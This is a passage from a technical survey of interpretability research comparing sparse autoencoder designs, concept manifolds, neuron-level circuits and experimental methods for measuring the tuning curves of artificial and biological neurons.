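Combining entries helped less reliably on real data. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes of photographs and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. Combining five ReLU entries raised the F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768, but combining three raised it for one-star reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. Each added entry excludes some false alarms but also some true examples. Across all the SAEs they trained, a single TopK entry gave the best result for 12 of the 15 concepts. Competition between entries gives a TopK entry several boundaries, so it can isolate a region that would otherwise require several ReLU entries.

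An entry that seems to mix several concepts may therefore still be useful as one side of a more precise region. This weakens the case for SpaDE only for people willing to interpret entries in groups.

### One entry for both ends of an axis

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK prevent negative strengths. If a model stores "male" and "female" as opposite ends of one direction, an SAE that uses any of these functions needs two entries with opposite vectors. Zhu and colleagues consider this wasteful and propose AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ pre-activations furthest from zero, along with their signs. With $k = 2$ and pre-activations of 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.4, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5.

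One AbsTopK entry was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Like a gated neuron, an AbsTopK entry can be positive or negative, but the design doesn't guarantee that the two signs will have opposite meanings.

Zhu and colleagues trained the three kinds of SAE on four language models and report that AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. They also used the SAEs to steer models towards safer behaviour, and tested the results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the HarmBench safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. The MMLU score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.0 with JumpReLU and 75.2 with TopK. AbsTopK also scored higher than the other two on both tests in the other three layers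 they tried, though some margins were under one point.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) later got different results in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared TopK and AbsTopK with the same dictionary size and training procedure. They also trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and measured how similar the resulting dictionaries were, where 1 means identical apart from order and sign.

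| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity, TopK | Similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent concepts | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Artificial, clustered concepts | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK reduced the error by 29% and 15% on the artificial data. We would expect it to do well there, because Nelson and colleagues generated those data from concepts with both positive and negative strengths. On activations from real models, its error was 7% and 8% higher than TopK's. Its dictionaries were more consistent between training runs in all four cases.

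For any given dictionary, the best description that allows negative strengths is at least as accurate as the best one that doesn't. The higher error must therefore come from the encoder or from training, and it doesn't show that the features of real models are mostly one-sided. Nelson and colleagues suspect that a difference in training procedure explains why their result disagrees with the earlier one.

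The two studies also got different results on a practical test of whether switching off entries can remove a misleading association from a probe. Zhu and colleagues found a marked advantage for AbsTopK, but in Nelson and colleagues' test on Pythia-160M, AbsTopK scored 0.330 and TopK 0.381. Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favour TopK, because setting a TopK entry to zero clearly means that the concept is absent, whereas for a signed entry zero is the middle of a scale. There is some evidence that AbsTopK is consistent between training runs, but its advantage in accuracy depends on who trained it and how.

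### Curved concepts

Some concepts don't have two ends. Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that varied one quantity, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations for temperatures lay roughly along a line, those for days of the week around a circle, and those for years along a helix. The researchers call these shapes concept manifolds, and asked how an SAE represents them.

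In the simplest case, called capture, the same few entries are active for every value and only their strengths change. Two entries could be enough for a circle, because it lies in a plane. At the other extreme, called shattering, each entry covers a different stretch of the curve and hardly any two are active together. Dilution is in between, with many redundant entries that overlap.

To see when each case occurs, they trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations made by adding together a few known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs came closest to capture at $k = 4$. Lower values of $k$ broke the shapes up, and higher values diluted them.

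SAEs of five designs for Llama-3.1-8B were mostly in the diluted state. Reconstructing a manifold well took far more entries than it has dimensions. Many single entries had smooth, localised tuning curves, like those of the curve detectors. Among the entries that represented years, some were active at ten-year intervals, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

Most of these prototype-like peaks came from encoders that have no prototypes. A half-space entry has a peaked tuning curve around a circle, as the ReLU neuron on the unit circle did. On a helix, a boundary parallel to the axis cuts off the same side of every turn, which would produce peaks at regular intervals.

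The manifolds seem to affect what the model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the two days changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found step-like changes, but they steered at an early layer, which left more layers to sharpen the transition. The two results may therefore be compatible.

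If a concept is spread over many entries, researchers need a way to find those entries. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which entries tend to be active together and which exclude one another, after allowing for how often each is active. This worked better than looking for entries with similar vectors, since two entries that cover different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

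### Concepts as directions and as points

Bhalla and colleagues argue that SpaDE's decoder keeps it from being the natural tool for a curved concept, even though its prototypes can sit along the curve. SpaDE's entries are points whose strengths sum to 1, so the decoder can only take a weighted average of them. In most SAEs, the entries are directions, and the decoder can add any amount of each.

An average can't easily describe several independent concepts at once. Suppose a text may or may not be in French, and may or may not be about money. Two directions cover all four combinations because their vectors add, but we would need a separate point for each combination. Describing 20 independent yes-or-no concepts would take 20 directions or 2²⁰ (about a million) points.

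Bhalla and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two manifolds in subspaces at right angles. If the points cover every combination of the two concepts, each point represents one combination, and none represents a value of the first concept alone.

The results from their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with the argument. SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance in the activations, while every direction-based SAE explained at least 84%. They included SpaDE only for comparison, so a version with better settings might do better. But the gap is large, and we would expect one in a language model whose activations combine many concepts. Prototypes worked well for the photographs and parts of speech, where each example had a single label.

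The argument is against requiring strengths to sum to 1, not against using distance. Bhalla and colleagues suggest giving each concept its own set of points and adding the results, but they haven't tested this.

### Circuits made of neurons

All these designs replace the model's neurons with new units, on the assumption that a description in terms of neurons would be too long. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE entries.

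They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this preference. They estimated how much each unit contributes to it and kept the largest contributors. Then they fixed every other unit at its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained. Suppose the intact model favours "are" by 4 points and the model with every unit fixed favours neither verb. If the circuit alone favours "are" by 3.8 points, it is 95% faithful. They also ran the reverse test, in which fixing only the circuit's units should remove the preference.

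About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they represented the MLP by the block's output, in which each number mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The result also depends on the method used to estimate a unit's contribution. With integrated gradients, a common method that averages the effect of many small changes, SAE entries still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The gap closed with RelP, which treats each gate's current effect as a constant and divides the credit for a gated neuron's output equally between its two inputs. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so RelP affected only which units they chose, not how they scored them.

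Neurons also have the practical advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so circuits made of SAE entries could include the error as an extra unit that nobody can interpret.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons in a circuit are interpretable by asking the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into six groups, with meanings such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

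## How to measure the shape of a feature's tuning

A description such as "Texas" or "say a capital" names what a neuron responds to, but not how the response changes as a text becomes more or less about Texas. The weights give part of the answer. Anyone who can read them knows whether a neuron has a gate, and at what angle the gate vector lies to the linear input vector. But they don't directly give the response to a property of the text, such as the year it mentions, because earlier layers have already transformed the text. Finding that takes an experiment, which can go in five steps:

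1. Collect inputs from the neuron's whole activation range, at both signs.
2. Vary one property and hold the others fixed.
3. Vary a second property as well.
4. Fit several candidate curves and compare them on data that played no part in the fitting.
5. Change the neuron's activation at several levels and measure the effect on the output.

### Sampling beyond the top examples

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that looking only at top examples can mislead researchers, because the pattern they see can depend on the dataset. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated "neuron 221" in BERT, an early language model, asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling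 things out of pockets and briefcases.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four collections of text. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets.

The top sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space had patterns just as often, in 82% of sets. One reason is that similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood. The four collections also occupy different parts of the space, so this neighbourhood differs from one collection to the next. Suppose a neuron's response equals the first of two coordinates, and song questions lie around (5, 10) while historical events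 lie around (5, −10). Both groups produce a response of about 5, although they have nothing else in common. This is possible because the neuron's level sets are flat. A neuron with one narrow peak couldn't respond strongly to both groups, because they are too far apart.

Shone and Dunlap list this illusion as one reason researchers turned away from neurons. But the "neurons" in the BERT study are the 768 entries of the final layer's output vector, not units in the hidden layer of an MLP block. It's less surprising that these entries do no better than random directions, since they don't each have their own nonlinearity.

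Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the whole range of activations. They sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four collections, though chance would give about one pair in 13 million if the collections were independent. So some of BERT's directions have a consistent relationship with particular words, but most of the relationships that look steady in one collection don't hold in all four.

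A random sample of texts doesn't cover the range well either, because strong activations are rare. If the active values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, only 0.7% of them are above 5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies language models that limit how many neurons can be active at once, picks active examples in proportion to their strength. Under the same distribution, 4% of the examples picked this way would be above 5, and 26% would still be below 1. Sampling equal numbers from each band of activation, as researchers did for the curve detector 3b:379, covers the top more evenly. Researchers who do this also need to record how common each band is, so that they can work out which meaning accounts for most of the neuron's output.

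For a gated neuron, it makes sense to sample each combination of gate and linear signs separately, as Gerstner and Schütze did.

### Varying one property

Suppose the samples suggest that a neuron responds to recent dates. In natural text, later dates tend to come with more modern vocabulary, and the neuron may respond only to the vocabulary. If date and modern vocabulary have a correlation of 0.8, and the response rises by 1 for each standard deviation of modern vocabulary, a regression on the date alone gives a slope of 0.8 per standard deviation of date. Changing only the date in otherwise identical sentences would give a slope of 0.

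Edited sentences can also be unlike anything in the training data, such as "In 1820, she charged her phone", and the neuron may respond to the oddity. It helps to use many different sentences and to check that their curve resembles the one for natural sentences with the same dates and similar vocabulary. Each sentence's curve should also be plotted separately before averaging. If ten sentences each switch the neuron on abruptly but at different dates, the average rises almost like a ramp.

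For images, a model can make the edits. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the face patches of two monkeys and fitted two models to each recording site, using the responses to 800 photographs. One model took its features from a standard ResNet-50, and the other from a version trained to resist small image changes designed to mislead it. Both predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

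The researchers then used each model to change ten photographs gradually, in the direction the model predicted would raise or lower the response. They made 11 versions of each photograph, with evenly spaced predicted responses, and showed them to the monkey the next day. For the five most reliable sites in the first monkey, the correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.855 with the robust model and 0.470 with the standard one. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model had mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard model had relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

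A sweep like this comes much closer to measuring a tuning curve than a list of top images does, but the correlation alone doesn't give the curve's shape. A noiseless neuron that stays silent for the first six of the 11 steps and then rises in a straight line has a correlation of 0.89 with the predictions. One that switches from off to fully on after the sixth step has a correlation of 0.87. Both are higher than the robust model's 0.855, so a high correlation could come from a steady rise, a rise that starts at a threshold, or an abrupt switch. Telling these apart requires plotting the responses at all 11 steps.

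The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) extends the comparison to other leading models, which had also seemed to predict neural responses equally well. Its sweeps target 11 firing rates, some far beyond a neuron's normal range. These extreme targets help distinguish a ramp from a response that levels off, since the two can look the same within the normal range, but they also take the images further from the model's training data.

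*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that predicts well can fail at this task. Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature $x_1$, which has a standard deviation of 1 across natural images. Another feature, $x_2$, represents fine detail and has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A regression might wrongly estimate the response as $x_1 + 3x_2$. Its predictions for natural images would still correlate at 0.99 with the real responses, because $x_2$ hardly varies. But the quickest way to raise the predicted response is to change mainly $x_2$. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the prediction by 3.16 and the real response by 0.32.

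This matches Wang and colleagues' finding that unsuccessful models tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. Some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would work. The same weakness could affect any tuning curve found by searching a model of a neuron, as well as the suppressive images that the dual-feature study tested only on other models.

### Varying a second property

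A curve for one property can't distinguish a ramp from a peak centred further out, or reveal a gate, so the next table shows four changes to an input. Let $a$ be the property that the neuron seems to respond to, $g$ a possible second condition, and $s$ an unrelated property at right angles to both. The input starts at $a=3$, $g=2$ and $s=0$, and $d$ in the peak's formula is the distance from that point.

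| Tuning shape | Start | Double the input's length | Reverse it | Move it sideways ($s=3$) | Switch off the second condition ($g=-2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $a$ | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ramp with threshold, $\max(0, a-1)$ | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid, $10/(1+e^{3-a})$ | 5 | 9.5 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak, $10\,e^{-d^2/8}$ | 10 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Gated product, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\times a$ | 5.3 | 23.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 | −0.7 |

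No single column separates all five shapes. Doubling the input's length more than doubles the response for both the threshold and the gate, and both the peak and the gated product respond much less when the second condition is off. The sideways step separates the peak from the gated product, because only the peak's response falls. The step has to be tried in more than one direction, since a stretched peak may be almost flat in some directions and steep in others.

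The result also depends on where the starting input lies relative to the peak. In the table, the starting input is at the peak. If the peak were twice as far out, doubling the input would raise the response, as it does for a ramp. It is therefore better to lengthen the input in several steps, until the response falls or the input is clearly beyond the range of real data.

In a transformer, the result depends on whether the change comes before or after normalisation. Doubling the residual-stream vector before normalisation has almost no effect on any of these neurons. A sideways step before normalisation can make a ramp look like a peak. The starting input has a length of 3.6, and adding 3 sideways raises this to 4.7. If normalisation then shrinks the vector back to 3.6, $a$ falls from 3 to 2.3, and the linear neuron's response falls too.

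Changing the vector after normalisation avoids this problem, but the neuron then receives inputs of a length that the model never produces. The results describe the neuron's formula rather than its behaviour on text. Measuring that behaviour requires changing the text itself or rotating the vector while keeping its length fixed. Under rotation, even a neuron with a plain ramp response should show a peak.

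### Fitting the curves

Researchers choose the slope, threshold, height and width in these formulas to best fit the measured responses. This gives more flexible formulas an unfair advantage. A sigmoid, for example, can imitate a straight line over a limited range, so it almost never fits much worse than one. The formulas should therefore be compared on new data, preferably new sentences rather than further edits of the same ones. When Zhang and colleagues looked for rules that describe when sparse autoencoder entries are active, they obtained a rule for 79% of randomly chosen entries, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The rules usually described only the core of what activates an entry.

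It also helps to hold out the ends of the range when fitting, because a sigmoid can be nearly straight in the middle. Between $a=2$ and $a=4$, the sigmoid in the table differs from a straight line by less than 0.1, but at $a=6$ the same line gives 11.9 and the sigmoid gives 9.5. If a sigmoid fits best, its 10% and 90% points also give the steepness $W$.

An artificial neuron's response contains no noise, so a complete description would explain all of its variance. Any variance the best curve leaves unexplained must come from an imperfect formula or from properties the experiment didn't include. Plotting the residuals against other properties, as for a probe, can help find the missing ones.

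### When the measurement averages over neurons

Carlin and Kriegeskorte compared ramps and exemplars using fMRI, which measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. For each of ten volunteers, they generated 12 faces, placed at three distances from the average face in each of four directions. The volunteers saw each face from the left and the right. Carlin and Kriegeskorte measured how much the brain's response patterns differed between each pair of images, and fitted models of ramp-shaped and exemplar units to these differences. They then tested each model on a volunteer and faces that they had left out of the fitting.

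The pattern differences barely distinguished the models. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the ramp model and the Gaussian exemplar model fit them about equally well. Both models also explained nearly everything that could be explained in the volunteers' judgements of which faces looked alike.

The region's average activity was more informative. It rose for more distinctive faces, as the ramp model predicted. The exemplar model predicted a fall, because most of its units preferred faces near the average, and a distinctive face was far from those. Carlin and Kriegeskorte also tried an exemplar model in which more units preferred distinctive faces, but it predicted new data considerably worse.

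This is stronger evidence against one arrangement of exemplar units than it is for ramps. A model with nothing specific to faces, which only filtered the images for edges of different sizes and orientations, did as well as the ramp model on both measures. The distinctive faces may simply have contained more local contrast.

Averaging can also create a tuning shape that no neuron has. If one unit responds to wide faces with $\max(0,x)$ and another responds to narrow ones with $\max(0,-x)$, where $x=0$ is the average width, their mean is $|x|/2$, which is lowest for the average face and rises on both sides. A voxel containing both units would seem to measure how unusual a face is, although neither unit does. Carlin and Kriegeskorte's ramp model needed an averaging step like this to perform well. The averaging explained why a step away from the average face changed the response patterns more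 than an equal step sideways.

Coarse measurements can rule out a model that predicts the wrong average response, but they can't show the shape of individual responses. Chang and Tsao could distinguish ramp tuning from exemplar tuning because they recorded from single cells.

### Changing the activation itself

Even when a neuron's ramp is well measured, later layers might depend only on whether the neuron is active, not on how strongly. Researchers can test this by dividing the activations into bands and changing one band at a time.

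Setting the activations in a band to zero tests whether they matter at all, while replacing each with the band's average tests whether the differences between them matter. Suppose a neuron's active values are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If replacing them all with 0 makes the model's predictions worse but replacing them all with 5.5 doesn't change the predictions, the model uses the neuron as a switch. If replacing them with 5.5 also makes the predictions worse, the model uses the differences between the values.

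Most ablation studies make only the first kind of change. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at the two extremes of their range, which showed where activations matter but not whether the model needs their exact sizes. Researchers can also compare bands more fairly by dividing each effect by the size of the change they made.

### Testing written descriptions

Researchers often test their understanding of a neuron by giving a language model a written description of it and asking the model to predict the neuron's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues used three such tests, but only one directly concerns the shape of the neuron's tuning.

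The first was detection, in which the model had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the silent passages were random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions name the right subject, but weak evidence that they capture thresholds or gates. Suppose the neuron that responds to money only in legal contracts is described just as "money". If 2% of random passages mention money, the description is right about every active passage and 98% of the silent ones, for a score of 99%. If the silent passages were all about money outside contracts, the score would be 50%.

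A fairer detection test therefore needs silent passages that nearly activate the neuron, and active passages from the whole range of activation strengths. *Sparse Transformer* partly does this. For each of 100 neurons, a language model classified ten silent passages and ten active ones sampled by activation strength. The classifier was right 86.6% of the time, a score 43% higher than for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss, but it gave only yes-or-no answers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that reducing activations to on or off loses information. It instead describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which also predicts how strongly the neuron will respond.

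Simulation requires a predicted activation at every token, so it can test the shape of a feature's tuning. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put simulated activations in its place. At high activations, this undid 73% of the damage that they estimated the best possible simulation could undo.

Part of that success might not require getting the shape right. If the active values again run evenly from 1 to 10, a simulation that outputs 5.5 whenever the neuron is active removes 79% of the squared error caused by switching the neuron off. If the damage is proportional to the squared error, an on-off description that was always right about when the neuron was active would do slightly better than 73%. Real descriptions are sometimes wrong about when a neuron fires, so the 73% may well include some correct gradation. Comparing the simulation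 with an on-off version of itself would show how much of the 73% depends on gradation.

Older simulation tests score a description by the correlation between the activations it predicts and the actual ones. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that this favours descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on half the occurrences of the word "stop", and the word makes up 1% of a text. A simulation that marks every "stop" is wrong half the time it predicts a response, but its correlation with the neuron is 0.71. A description that omits a gate would therefore still score fairly high.

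The remaining test, writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any natural example, covers only the top end of the curve. Such text shows that the strongest natural examples are not the neuron's maximum, but we would expect this from either a ramp or a peak slightly beyond the data. Asking for texts that produce a quarter, half and three quarters of the maximum would test much more of the curve.

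### Starting from the weights

Avrahamy and colleagues avoid the choice of sample at the start, because their search for directions near a neuron's weight vectors needs only the weights. The method, called ROTATE, converts each direction into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and favours directions whose scores have a high kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \text{average of}\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3,$$

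where $z$ is a token's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If ten tokens in a thousand score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 95. A high value therefore means that a direction affects a few tokens strongly and most hardly at all. Repeating the search 50 times gives a set of "vocabulary channels".

The channels were tested by having a language model write 40 texts that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts reliably activated the neuron more than the others. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% and 58% of the channels passed, and in Gemma-2-2B-it, 46% and 47% did. Between 17% and 25% of random channels also passed. A second test checked whether the channels covered the neuron's strong activations. Given a text and five descriptions, a language model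 picked the matching channel 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels from the gate vector. Removing the channel that best matched a text brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one hardly changed it. Some difference is inevitable, because they matched each text to the channel with the largest dot product, and removing a channel lowers the gate input in proportion to that dot product. But the size of the difference suggests that the channels overlap little in the texts that activate them.

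ROTATE describes positive and negative activations separately, which top-example methods often don't do. Its advantage was largest below the very strongest activations. For activations ranked 100th to 500th, its descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with those from an automated method based on top examples. Against another method, which combined top examples with tokens identified from the weights, it nearly tied on the strongest activations and did better on the lower-ranked ones. These lower-ranked activations are still strong, since the 500th strongest in a sample of a million tokens is higher than 99.95% of the others.

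The neuron's gate still computes one dot product with one vector, so the 50 channels aren't separate tuning curves. They correspond to different kinds of text that lie towards that vector. This could explain why top examples from questions, encyclopaedias and novels can suggest different interpretations of the same neuron. It also makes the channels good candidates for the properties to vary in a controlled experiment, especially when a gate channel and a linear channel suggest two different conditions.
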